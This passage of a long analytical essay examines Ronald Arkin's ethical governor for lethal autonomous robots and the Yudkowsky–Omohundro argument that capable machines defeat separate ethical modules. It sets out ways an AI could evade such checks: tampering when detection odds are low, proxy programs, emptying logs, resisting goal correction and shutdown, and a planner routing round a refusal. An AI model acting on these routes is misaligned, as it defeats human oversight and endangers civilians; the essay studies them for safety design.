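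|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

In each row, the strike kills the same two people and damages the same building. On the high-necessity mission, the robot can make the mistake three times before it loses every weapon, which would kill six people instead of four. It may also keep its bombs longer. If the bombs' threshold were 50, for example, the first strike would disable them on a medium-necessity mission but leave them working on a high-necessity one.

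The law lets an attacker accept more civilian harm for a greater military advantage, but the governor already allows for this before the shot, when it checks the predicted harm against the necessity table. The adaptor deals with harm that nobody predicted, and a more important mission does not make the prediction more accurate. If anything, when the robot is allowed to cause more damage, a commander should want to know sooner that its estimates are unreliable.

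The two allowances can combine to remove the adaptor's check on civilian harm at the top of the governor's scale. Necessity 5 permits high collateral damage. If the estimator predicts "high" and the robot scores the result on the same four-step scale, the result can't be scored as worse than predicted. The robot's own check would then add no guilt, however many civilians the strike killed, and only criticism from people could raise the guilt total.

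### Reflection after the mission

Arkin's design included a further stage in which the system would review the causes of its guilt after a mission, which could lead to new prohibitions for later operations. After the helicopter's mission, for instance, the result might be a rule against dropping guided bombs within a certain distance of an occupied building. The prototype that Arkin and colleagues described in their 2012 journal paper did not yet include this stage.

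Reflection is the only part of the design where the system's own experience could alter its rules. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, accept such changes if people can inspect them. They want the operator to know what he is taking responsibility for, so the advisor must explain the changes to him before the next mission, and no change due to learning may take effect during a mission.

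But the two papers describe the changes differently. The 2012 paper mentions only new prohibitions, which can never permit a shot that was forbidden before. The 2009 paper refers more broadly to changing the set of constraints, which could include rewording or removing a prohibition. Since nobody had built the reflective stage, the difference had no practical effect, but a later designer would have to choose. A program that may only add prohibitions needs much less supervision than one that may edit them, though it could still make the robot useless by adding too many.

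In a single sentence, Arkin and colleagues also suggested that the adaptor's parameters might come from trials in simulation or from reinforcement learning "yet to be developed". In reinforcement learning, software adjusts itself by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. If engineers used it before deployment and then fixed the results, people could still check the numbers it chose. If it continued in service, the robot's experience would set the weights and thresholds that decide when it loses its weapons. A reward for destroyed targets would then favor small weights and high thresholds, because a robot that keeps its bombs destroys more. The team did not say whether they meant learning before deployment or in service. In 2009 they had advised against using subsymbolic machine learning, which stores what it learns in numbers instead of readable rules, in any ethical component.

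Arkin's later work on artificial emotions moved away from weapons. In a short paper, *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hoped to add compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse to robots that care for children or old people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on robots that must use moral emotions to reconcile the differing answers of several ethical frameworks. That would give an emotion variable a much larger role than it has in the adaptor, where it can only remove weapons.

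### What the operator must accept before a mission

The responsibility advisor is Arkin's answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime that one of them committed. Arkin and colleagues replied that people can explicitly accept responsibility before the robot is deployed, if the system makes clear what they are accepting. They admitted that it would be naïve to expect the advisor to solve every problem of this kind.

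The operator starts by entering his name, military identification number and the date of his latest training. The advisor checks these against a server, which in the prototype stood in for the Pentagon's intelligence network, and stops anyone who is untrained or unauthorized. The operator then selects a mission from a library instead of writing the orders himself. A commander has already approved every mission in the library.

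Next, the advisor shows him the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, and he must accept each before he can see the next. The explanations must cover how military necessity arises, how the robot establishes that a target is a combatant, and how it will choose a proportionate response. After each obligation, the prototype displays related cases from the news, each with a summary, the laws that apply and a rating of its relevance. The full design would also show him past missions by humans and robots, with expert ethicists' opinions of them, and he would have to confirm that he had read these.

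The advisor shows the operator only the prohibitions that have changed since his training, on the assumption that he learned the rest there. It rightly gives more emphasis to obligations, because only they can give the robot grounds to fire. But the operator's knowledge of the unchanged prohibitions depends on how well he remembers his training.

Finally, the operator types his name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor. Accepting responsibility does not loosen any rule. If he declines an obligation, the mission does not go ahead. He can also choose a different mission with different orders.

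Arkin's team tested the prototype by having an experimenter act as a new user and log on for two missions. One was the Taliban funeral, for which the advisor correctly showed an obligation to fire on the enemy and a prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other came from a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, and the pilot then receives an instruction to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the duties toward prisoners that this killing would violate.

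These trials showed that the right text appeared on the screen, but they could not show whether reading it improves anyone's behavior. Users may click the "next" button without reading the text. The team was still running experiments on the more important question of whether advised users follow the law more closely than unadvised ones. In his final report, Arkin told the Army that the project had completed all its goals, but the advisor paper of the same year describes the advisor as only partially implemented.

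### Editing the rules

Changing long-term memory requires two-key permission, an idea familiar from nuclear weapons, where one person can't act alone. This protects against a rogue or careless individual, but not if both people want the change. The software also doesn't distinguish a change that strengthens a prohibition from one that deletes it.

Whoever adds a constraint to either memory must first take responsibility for how it is worded and whether it is ethically appropriate. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the person who writes the rules of engagement and the person who translates them into a form the machine can use. They note that badly written or badly explained rules of engagement have contributed to unnecessary deaths among human troops. They expect a formal process to test a constraint before it is used in the field. If long-term memory changes after an operator's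 training, the operator must learn of the change before using the robot and confirm in writing that he understands its consequences.

Adding an obligation to short-term memory is the easiest way to make the robot more permissive. The safeguards are the commander's approval of the mission and the operator's acceptance of each obligation, but short-term memory has no two-key requirement of its own.

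The active flag on each constraint lets mission planners change the robot's conduct without changing any text. It also marks the constraints that operators have overridden. A lawyer reading the database would still find the rule against attacking near a cemetery, but might not notice that it was off unless he checked the flag.

### Stopping a shot and forcing one

The negative override stops the robot from firing. Arkin described it to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button" marked "don't shoot". One operator can use it from the console immediately, without first reading an explanation, even if the mission's orders call for an attack. At worst, using it spares an enemy or spoils a mission.

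The positive override lets the robot take a shot that the governor has blocked, and Arkin and colleagues made it much harder to use. The advisor lists every constraint that the shot would violate, with the reasoning behind each, any expert opinion on similar cases, and the text of the law if the operator asks for it. The operator must tick off each constraint to show that he understands it. Then two authorized people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must send separate coded messages in the right order, and neither message may come from the robot's own platform. This rule adapts a safety precept for unmanned weapons that government and industry drew up together.

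Once the override takes effect, the system records it and sends a message to military lawyers. In the 2009 paper, the message also goes to international authorities. Arkin hoped that knowing about the message would discourage soldiers from ordering illegal attacks, though the lawyers receive it too late to prevent one.

Arkin took the justification for a positive override from Walzer, who thought that leaders may break the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe, and must then bear the guilt. In Arkin's design, only humans can make that exception. When they do, the machine stops counting as an autonomous robot and becomes an extension of the soldier, so the humans are responsible. The procedure checks that two people agree, but does not test whether a catastrophe is imminent. Arkin and colleagues wrote that it may be wise to leave out the positive override, so that the system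 could err only on the side of not firing.

An operator may also take direct control of the weapons. Even then, the system should keep checking the constraints and warn him of any that a shot would violate. It should also warn him if no obligation supports the shot. He would then have to pull the trigger a second time to fire.

The logic that Arkin and colleagues propose for combining these commands can turn an operator's order to hold fire into permission to fire. A variable called Permission-to-Fire holds the governor's decision, and the operator's override is combined with it by an exclusive-or function, which returns true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The governor's decision therefore stands unless there is an override, which reverses it, whichever way it went. Suppose an operator presses the red button while the governor is permitting an attack on a convoy, and the robot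 holds fire. The convoy then stops beside a shrine. The governor reruns its tests for every command, so it changes its decision to "do not fire". If the operator's override is still in force, the exclusive-or now gives the robot permission to fire.

The two-key rule should prevent this, because a change from "do not fire" to "fire" needs two people. But the software would have to check the direction of the change every time the governor runs, not only when the operator presses the button. A safer design would give the stop command its own variable, which could only block a shot. The override interface was still a concept when Arkin's team described it, so the problem may never have come up in practice.

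Operators can also override the adaptor and restore weapons that guilt has disabled. In the helicopter demonstration, the operator begins such an override after the second strike. Arkin and colleagues require anyone who does this to take responsibility explicitly and accept an external review afterward. They do not mention a second key when describing the adaptor, although their general rule for overriding ethical control seems to require one. The operator's decision is hard because the robot has just killed more civilians than it predicted, twice, and the override would send it back into action with the same estimator.

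| Change | Who or what makes it | When | Can it loosen the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing prohibitions in long-term memory | Two authorized people | Before a mission | Yes, if they weaken or delete one |
| Loading a mission's orders into short-term memory | Commander, with the operator's acceptance | Before a mission | Yes, because new obligations allow new targets |
| Switching a constraint's active flag | Mission planners, or operators as part of an override | Before or during a mission | Yes, if it turns off a prohibition |
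| Setting certainty thresholds, necessity ratings, zones and weapon figures | Designers and commanders | Before a mission | Yes |
| Setting the adaptor's weights, thresholds and maximum | Designers and commanders | Before a mission | Yes, because the robot can keep its weapons for longer |
| Marking a surrendered or badly wounded enemy as a noncombatant | Governor | During a mission | No |
| Raising guilt and disabling weapons | Adaptor, partly in response to human criticism | During a mission | No |
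| Negative override | One operator | During a mission, at once | No, if the software handles it as a pure stop |
| Positive override | Two authorized people | During a mission | Yes |
| Override of the adaptor | Operator, who accepts responsibility and later review | During a mission | Yes, because it restores weapons |
| Restoring weapons after a review | People conducting the after-action review | After a mission | Yes, compared with the end of the last mission |
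| Reflection on the causes of guilt (not implemented by 2012) | Adaptor's reflective stage | Between missions | Not if it can only add prohibitions |
| Reinforcement learning of the adaptor's parameters (only suggested) | Learning software | Left open | Yes |

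## The view that a separate ethical module will not hold

A person has to make most of the changes that can loosen the rules on Arkin's robot. The self-modification objection concerns a machine that makes such changes itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, worked out the argument in 2001, five years before Arkin's project began. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a shorter and more general version in 2008, though neither was writing about weapons.

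### Inhibitions that the machine has no reason to keep

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to build an AI that would help people and avoid harming them, even after it became far more intelligent than its makers. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to build such an AI, published the text. The text's central case is a "seed AI", a program that can read and rewrite all of its own source code and uses this ability to improve itself.

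The usual plan for keeping such a machine safe was to program inhibitions into it, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Yudkowsky thought this would fail because a seed AI revises itself many times, each time deciding which parts of its code to keep. It judges a part by what it believes the part is for and whether that purpose serves its goals. If it finds no such purpose, it may delete the part as dead code. An inhibition would therefore last only if the machine would have chosen it anyway.

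One of Yudkowsky's examples is a sorting routine. If programmers swap a fast routine for a slow one, a self-improving program will eventually swap it back, because fast sorting helps with whatever the program is doing. If they delete the routine, the program will write a new one. If they add code that makes the program believe the sky is green and ignore all contrary evidence, a simple program will go on believing it, but one that can examine its own beliefs will eventually notice the anomaly and correct it. He expected such a program to remove inhibitions imposed from outside in the same way.

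He also denied that writing something into the source code gives it special authority. A machine that understands where its code came from will treat a line of code only as evidence that a programmer once thought the line was a good idea. Writing a craving for ice cream into its code will work no better than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the console.

Making the rule absolute doesn't help either, because an "unconditional" rule in software is one that ignores circumstances, and it is no harder to delete than any other. Absolute commitments do strengthen people, and a dieter who never eats cookies may have an easier time than one who decides cookie by cookie. Programmers could add a second rule to protect the first, but the machine would have no more reason to keep the second, so they would need a third. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp". Designers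 in this position have to treat every gain in the machine's intelligence as a threat.

Yudkowsky's alternative was to build safeguards that the machine would agree to. A well-designed AI assessing a new, untested AI would probably conclude that the other one needs safeguards, since new software tends to contain faults. If it doesn't favor itself, it should reach the same conclusion about its own code. Yudkowsky thought self-favoring was a product of human evolution and would not appear in an AI unless somebody put it there.

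A machine has a reason to consent to a safeguard against its own faults only while its goals are good, so consent is hardest to get when the safeguard is most needed. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost". He used nearly the same words in *What is Friendly AI?*, a short article from the same year. He concluded that the effort should go into the goals rather than into restraints. Someone who doubts that programmers can get the goals right might conclude that they need both.

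### A safeguard he was willing to bolt on

Yudkowsky limited the argument to mature AIs. He thought a young AI could tolerate a feature that doesn't fit its goals because it can't yet see the mismatch. For primitive systems, he even proposed an external module, a counter that tracks how many improvements a program has made to itself.

If the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, the counter would alert the programmers and stop further self-improvement after 50,000 improvements without their approval. If the total still reached 51,000, it would save the program and shut it down. Yudkowsky considered this mundane programming that would work in any self-improving system, however simple. The counter does not depend on the program's cooperation, as long as the program is too simple to rewrite it. He thought the counter would probably trigger early enough, but he worried that the AI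 might delete it, mistaking it for a bug.

Yudkowsky presented his claim that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI as a conservative assumption. An engineer designing a toll bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks, and Yudkowsky similarly wanted AI designers to plan for the most powerful machine. This is a sensible way to choose a safety margin, but it is not evidence that a particular constraint on a particular machine will fail.

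### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will show certain "drives" whatever their goals, unless their designers take great care to prevent it. Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, is the transcript of a March 2008 workshop talk in which he summarized the argument using the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. By his argument, the robot will resist being switched off because that would stop it from playing, and it will try to break into other machines because more computing power would help it play better.

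The argument covers any system that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. Omohundro thought that such systems would come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without being better off by his own standards, and other people could take advantage of him. A machine that can inspect and repair itself has a reason to remove inconsistencies like this. It then acts as if it were maximizing a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

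This step threatens ethical constraints only if they are outside the utility function. A chess robot that counts its wins and subtracts a large penalty for every computer it breaks into is consistent, and the penalty gives nobody a way to exploit it.

Omohundro asked whether designers could forbid a machine to improve itself. They might use the operating system to block access to its code, but he argued that an intelligent machine would treat any barriers as "problems to solve" if changing the code would serve its goals. Designers might instead give the machine a revulsion against changing its own code. He expected it to get around that too, perhaps by building other programs to do what it could not do itself.

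These barriers are meant to stop self-improvement, and Omohundro did not discuss a module that checks whether actions are ethical. His argument extends easily to one, because it depends only on the barrier standing between the machine and its goal, but it is stronger for some modules than for others. Self-improvement helps with almost any goal, so a ban on it gets in the way nearly all the time, while an ethical rule may do so only occasionally.

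### Four conditions

Yudkowsky and Omohundro described what a very capable machine would do, without listing what a machine must be like before the argument applies to it. For a machine to defeat its ethical module deliberately, four things have to be true:

1. The machine represents the module as an obstacle, so that its planning takes account of what the module blocks.
2. The machine would achieve more of its goal without the module, even after allowing for the cost and risk of getting past it.
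3. The machine can alter the module, or it can act in ways that the module does not check.
4. The machine searches well enough to find one of these ways.

Suppose a chess robot has a checker that blocks any attempt to connect to an outside computer. If the robot has no record of why its connections fail, it will treat a blocked connection like a power cut and have no reason to do anything about the checker in particular. To work around the checker, it only needs to record that commands of one kind fail and choose its next plan accordingly, even if it has no idea of ethics or of being under control.

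Whether the robot gains by getting past the checker depends partly on the people watching it. Say it expects to win 1,000 games with the checker in place and 1,200 without it, and its owners will switch it off for good, before it wins any more games, if they catch it tampering. If p is the chance that they catch it, tampering pays only if

(1 − p) × 1,200 > 1,000

which means that p must be below one in six, or about 17%. With a 10% chance of discovery the robot should try, and with a 25% chance it should leave the checker alone. So a module that a machine could remove may still hold, as long as people check on it often enough. The protection weakens as the prize grows: if the robot expected to win 10,000 games without the checker, tampering would pay unless the chance of discovery was at least 90%.

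A robot needs write access to alter the module, and designers can often deny it that access. To act outside what the module checks, the robot only needs to be able to do several kinds of things, as nearly any useful robot can. The last condition concerns the quality of the search. A chess program that considers only legal moves will never find a plan that involves the network, however deeply it searches. A program that plans over everything a computer can do may find one.

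If any of the four conditions fails, the machine will not defeat the module on purpose. The objection is less fragile than this makes it look, because the conditions are not independent and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. A more capable machine is likely to have a better model of what stops it, more ways to act and a stronger search, so three of the conditions tend to become true together. It may also get better at avoiding discovery, which affects the fourth. The objection is therefore weak for a simple machine and strong for a very capable one, with no obvious point in between where it begins to apply.

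An AI can also delete a module by accident, which requires much less than deliberate removal. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might delete his counter as a bug. It could do this without seeing the counter as an obstacle or gaining anything by removing it, as long as it could edit the code and tended to clean it up. Write protection and telling the machine what the module is for are both good defenses against this.

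### Reaching the result with the module untouched

Omohundro argued that there are "a million ways to get around constraints", and his examples show that a machine can get around the module without rewriting its own code. A machine that won't change its code can write a separate program, a proxy, to do the forbidden computing. Or it can build what he called an interpreted layer, in which its original code stays the same but runs a second program on top of itself, and the machine makes its changes there. An inspector who compared the original code with a backup copy would find no difference.

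The chess robot doesn't need either trick. The checker blocks connections to outside computers, but the robot could send its owner's friends a chess puzzle with a helpful program attached, which would run on their machines. The checker would examine every command the robot issued and find nothing to block, because it looks only for connections, and the friends would make those themselves.

In general, a module examines some set of commands, K, and forbids a subset of them, U. It prevents a bad outcome only if

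every plan that leads to the outcome contains at least one command in U

If even one plan avoids U, a machine that finds it can carry it out while the module works perfectly. This depends on how the designers defined U and how many different plans the machine can make, not on whether the machine can rewrite itself.

Designers can respond by making U larger, but then the module blocks more harmless actions as well. A checker that forbids the robot to send any file to anyone would stop the puzzle trick, but it would also stop the robot from sending its owner the record of a game. Designers could instead have the module forbid outcomes, such as a break-in, however the plan reaches them. The module would then have to predict where the machine's plans lead, and if it is much worse at predicting than the machine is at planning, it will miss the cleverer plans. The remaining option is to limit what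 the machine searches for, which works well for a narrow machine but takes away more of the machine's intended abilities the more general it is supposed to be.

Omohundro compared trying to block every route to whacking moles and thought it hopeless. He may well be right about a machine as capable as the one he had in mind. The number of routes open to a real machine depends on its actuators, connections and planner, and some machines may have few enough to check one by one.

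### Goals the machine protects

By the same reasoning, an ethical constraint looks more secure as part of the machine's own goals than in a separate module. Omohundro argued that AI systems will try to preserve their utility functions, because a machine that changes its goals will be less likely to achieve its current ones. In his example, an agent that loves books has good reason to refuse when an arsonist tries to persuade it to adopt the goal of burning them, because it would later destroy what it now values.

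Consider the chess robot again, and a proposal to get rid of its restriction on break-ins. Without the restriction it expects to win 200 more games and to break into five computers. If its goal is simply to win games, with the checker attached from outside, the proposal scores +200 and the robot should accept it. Now suppose there is no checker, and the goal itself is games won minus 1,000 for each computer broken into. The proposal is then to delete the penalty, and the robot scores it by the goal it has now:

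200 − (5 × 1,000) = −4,800

The robot should refuse to delete the penalty and should resist anyone else who tries to. The restriction and the robot's abilities are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether breaking in counts against the robot's goal.

Yudkowsky had made the same point about his Friendly AI. He argued that a self-modifying Friendly AI would not want to change its goals, since changing them would probably lead to unfriendly results. He and Omohundro were therefore arguing against attaching an ethical constraint to a machine whose goals have no place for it, not claiming that ethical constraints in general are bound to fail.

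One difficulty with putting a constraint into the goals is that the goal has to refer to the world and not to a record of it. Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot told to make its win counter as large as possible could increase the counter without playing chess. Similarly, a robot that loses points for every entry in a log of break-ins could keep its score high by emptying the log.

A machine that protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. Suppose the programmers word the penalty badly, so that it covers every connection to another computer, including those needed for online chess. The robot refuses to play online. When the programmers try to correct the wording, the robot has a reason to stop them, because under its current goal the corrected version leads to thousands of penalized connections. If the penalty were in an outside module instead, they could fix it by changing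 one line. That is a real advantage, and it may be the deciding one for a machine too simple to defeat the module.

Yudkowsky saw this problem and devoted much of his text to it. He proposed that the machine should treat its stated goals as uncertain and take what the programmers say as evidence about the right goals. A correction would then be useful information, and the machine would have no reason to resist it. He thought designers must add this feature before the machine can resist changes to its goals. He described one of his main conclusions about the full design as "still very tentative".

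Omohundro listed three exceptions to the tendency of machines to protect their goals. A machine might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored utility function, or it might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use, to save memory. It might also add a desire for retaliation and let its enemies know, to discourage attacks. He seemed to regard the first two as unlikely curiosities. The third is closer to military matters, since deterrence works this way. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes another case in which a machine would change its own goals.

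Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in the wider theory, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom also developed. One of the four areas he examined was the messiness of human motivation. People are intelligent and pursue goals, but they don't usually guard a fixed set of them for life, so the theory needs to explain why machines would. These are reasons to treat goal preservation as a tendency whose strength depends on how the machine works. Yudkowsky and Omohundro made theoretical arguments and had no machine of the relevant kind to test them on.

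### What these researchers said about Arkin

Yudkowsky could not have discussed Arkin's governor in 2001, and his list of references does not include Arkin, but Omohundro mentioned him. Both men's papers appeared in the proceedings of the first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, held in Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. The second part of Arkin's paper on governing lethal behavior is on pages 51 to 62, and Omohundro's paper on the basic drives is on pages 483 to 492. Omohundro gave his talk on 3 March, at the workshop after the conference.

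Omohundro opened by referring to Arkin, who had ended his talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that even chess robots could be harmful. He didn't mention Arkin or his robots again, describe the governor, or say whether it would hold. More generally, he said that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those discussed at the conference, would develop in the way he described. Taken literally, that covers Arkin's robot, but only in a version powerful enough to learn and improve itself as Omohundro's argument requires.

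Neither Yudkowsky nor Omohundro applied the self-modification objection to Arkin by name. It is a general argument about very capable machines, so anyone who uses it against the governor has to show that the robot meets its conditions.

Later critics targeted machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that behave ethically, which includes the governor. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called it a wrong approach in the title of a 2012 paper. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about machine ethics with Louie Helm in the same year, recommended what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the "security mindset", according to the encyclopedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence*. This mindset means imagining how a system could fail instead of thinking about how it will work. It is good advice for anyone testing a governor, whether or not the robot can rewrite itself.

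People who build ethical machines seem to have had little contact with people who worry about powerful ones. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They left "Friendly AI" out of their search terms because they considered it a name for theoretical approaches, and they credited the term to Yampolskiy, although Yudkowsky had used it in the title of his 2001 text. The exclusion was reasonable for a survey of working designs, but it meant that the search did not target the argument that such designs might not last.

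In 2019 Arkin wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems: A Roadmapping Exercise* with a group that included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites 2019 work by Arkin and colleagues on the spread of increasingly autonomous weapons, which militant groups already use and Western democracies are likely to use more. This spread raises a policy question whether or not a weapon could ever remove its own ethical module.

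## The view that the objection does not reach Arkin's robot

In his 2009 report on the responsibility advisor, Arkin set a rule about what an armed robot may learn and when. He meant it to settle a dispute about blame, but it also rules out much of what Yudkowsky and Omohundro feared, at least in the parts of the robot it covers.

### The answer to Matthias

The dispute was with Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing center. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. A machine normally comes with a manual describing its behavior, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility because she can predict the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. But if the machine rewrites its own rules while it works, the manufacturer can't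 describe its behavior and the operator can't predict it.

One of Matthias's examples is an office elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen the delay, because by then the elevator's settings came partly from the building's traffic. Matthias added that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and its maker has to allow them.

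He did not think all AI programs had this problem. A symbolic program stores its knowledge as explicit facts and rules that people can read and correct, whereas a neural network spreads its knowledge over many numerical weights, and people can only infer it by testing the network. Arkin and colleagues quoted his point about symbolic programs to defend their own rule on learning. They did not "currently" advocate subsymbolic learning for any ethical component, and they accepted the adaptor's changes to the constraints only between missions and only if people could inspect them.

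This closes Matthias's responsibility gap for the ethical components. Before takeoff, the operator can know every rule that will determine whether the robot fires, and no learned rule will replace any of them during the flight. Arkin and colleagues also rejected a suggestion by the social scientist Perri 6 that military machines might set aside their rules of engagement in certain emergencies, because they did not trust a machine to do that on its own.

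They did not answer the other half of Matthias's argument, that society can't do without learning machines because fixed programs can't cope with changeable conditions. Battle is surely more changeable than an elevator's traffic. Arkin's later remarks suggest a reply, which is to send the robot only where conditions change less. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he said such systems belonged in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and in high-intensity wars between states rather than counterinsurgency. This reply is consistent, but it gives up a lot, including the kind of war behind his team's funeral test, which came from an incident involving the Taliban.

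### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies to the ethical components and doesn't mention the behavioral controller or the perception system. An engineer could add the governor to a robot whose controller had learned all of its behavior.

Perception is the harder case, because a good perception system may have to be a neural network. Matthias pointed out that networks can learn distinctions that their trainers can't write down as a procedure. Telling a fighter from a farmer carrying a long tool is probably one such distinction. The governor would apply readable rules to a statement, such as "the target is an enemy soldier", from a system nobody can read. Engineers could train the network and freeze it before a mission. That would satisfy the ban on learning in service, but not the demand that people be able to inspect what the machine has learned.

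Arkin's own practice went further than the written rule. He told Weng that in military work his laboratory tended to "engineer out" adaptiveness and machine learning, because he feared that a robot would start to generalize its targets in the field. He had no objection to learning after the action. His fear applies more to the controller and the perception system than to the governor, since they pick the targets. But this was one laboratory's habit, and others who fit a governor to a robot don't have to follow it.

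### The controller

The deliberate form of the self-modification objection requires a machine that represents the ethical module as an obstacle, gains by getting past it, has a way past it, and searches well enough to find that way. Arkin's robot is several programs joined together, and it makes sense to ask whether each one meets these conditions. Arkin has noted that he does not use "autonomy" in the philosophers' sense, which includes free will, but this doesn't settle whether the objection applies to his robot, because the objection doesn't require free will either.

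The controller chooses an action by combining the weighted responses of its behaviors, and nothing in that calculation represents the governor. Suppose the drone finds enemy soldiers in a cemetery, the controller proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it. A moment later the controller runs the same calculation on nearly the same data and proposes the same attack, as it would have done with the governor disconnected. A program whose output never depends on the governor's decisions can't be representing the governor as an obstacle.

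The controller also has nothing to gain from modifying itself. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it doesn't compare possible futures or keep a score, and its weights don't measure success, so a mission that destroys ten convoys is no better for it than one that destroys none. This defense would not cover a controller that engineers had trained to increase a reward, because that controller would have a score.

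A controller without goals can still get past the governor through repetition. The governor rebuilds its evidence for each new command, so each proposal is another chance for an error. Suppose the evidence generator fails to register the cemetery once in every 1,000 attempts, and the drone circles for a minute while the controller proposes ten attacks a second. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 600 proposals gets past the cultural rule is

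1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45%

Real sensor errors tend to come in runs, so the true figure would probably be lower. Requiring several approvals in a row would deal with most of the problem.

Repetition also matters when the sensors work perfectly. If the drone keeps proposing the attack while the soldiers walk out of the cemetery, the governor will let it fire as soon as the statement "close to a cultural landmark" becomes false, as long as the damage estimate passes. An observer might conclude that the machine had found where the rule stops applying and was exploiting it, when it had only been repeating the same proposal. In the team's simulation, the drone went back to its route after the governor blocked the shot, so it had little time to repeat the proposal.

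### The governor and the adaptor

Most of the governor can't undermine itself, because it only applies constraints that people have written. Only the collateral damage estimator runs a search, when it looks for the least harmful release point.

That search favors points where the estimator's figure is too low. If there are 100 release points, each of which would actually injure three people, and the estimator is often one too high or one too low, the search will choose a point with an estimate of two, the lowest on the list. The estimates may be right on average across all 100, but the estimate for the chosen point will usually be too low. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is a very mild version of what worried Omohundro, since a search has found a weakness in a check without anyone intending it. A second, independent estimate of the chosen point before firing would help.

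The adaptor catches some of these errors after the fact. It is also the one ethical component that changes itself during a mission, so it looks like the obvious place for the objection to get a hold. But its changes all go one way. If W(t) is the set of weapons the robot can use at time t, then for any later time t′ in the same mission,

W(t′) ⊆ W(t)

unless an operator overrides the adaptor. (The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.) Any weapon the robot can use after a change was available before it, and the governor still checks each shot. So the adaptor can't change itself into something that permits a forbidden attack.

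Losing its weapons can make the robot less useful, which is not always harmless. Arkin and colleagues left open the possibility that the robot would defend friendly soldiers under attack, and it could not do that without weapons.

The defense depends on the prototype having no component that acts to keep the guilt total low. The prototype only compares the total with a set of fixed thresholds. Suppose a later designer gave the planner both the guilt total and the goal of finishing a mission that requires weapons. The planner would do better whenever the damage assessment found fewer bodies, and it could lower the count by flying on after a strike instead of turning back to look. Omohundro's chess robot has the same fault, since it could raise its win counter without playing chess.

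Arkin described a more ambitious adaptor to Weng than the one in the prototype. He said he wanted a robot that had caused too much damage to become less likely to release the weapon again "under similar circumstances". To do that, the robot would have to generalize by judging which circumstances are similar. The prototype instead disables the whole class of weapon everywhere, which is crude and might strike a commander as wasteful, but requires no judgment that could go wrong.

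### The planner

The planner is the only part of the robot that looks ahead, and it could in principle meet all four conditions. It stores the mission's aims and receives information about which constraint blocked a shot. Arkin and colleagues say the planner gets this information so that it can inform the human commander, but they also let it revise the immediate tactics or the whole mission in response. A stored record that attacks near the cemetery fail is enough to represent the obstacle.

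The planner could gain from evading the governor if it ranks plans by how many enemy units they destroy, because every blocked shot would then lower a plan's score. It has no authorized way to edit the constraints, because Arkin gave that job to people. But it controls the robot's route and timing, and probably what the robot transmits, and the governor checks only commands that count as lethal.

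Resistance to being switched off, one of the motives Omohundro expected in such machines, is easier to keep out. Arkin and colleagues argued that a robot never needs self-defense as a justification for using force, and that it should value civilian lives above its own existence. They admitted that nothing guarantees designers would build it that way.

The prototype's planner was weak at search. The drone flew a predetermined path and resumed it after the governor blocked an attack, so the planner would not find a way round anything. The defense therefore holds for the robot Arkin's team simulated, but only because its planner was limited. I have found no principle in the design that would rule out a stronger planner, and the design included the report to the planner from the start.

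### Two planners and the same refusal

In the funeral test the planner receives the message that the cultural rule has blocked the attack. A simple planner strikes the soldiers off its list and flies on. A strong planner, built to find whatever sequence of actions gets the most enemy soldiers killed, would use the message as information. It now has the reason for the failure, and it can look for plans in which that reason doesn't arise:

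| Plan after the refusal | What the governor checks | Risk to the cemetery and the mourners |
|---|---|---|
| Resume the route | Nothing, since there is no attack | None |
| Wait until the soldiers have left, then attack | The attack | Low, if the damage estimate is right |
| Fly low over the funeral so that the crowd scatters, then attack the soldiers in the open | Only the final attack | The graves are safe, but frightened mourners may be running beside the soldiers |
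| Approach from behind trees that hide the graves from the sensors | The attack, with a statement missing | High |
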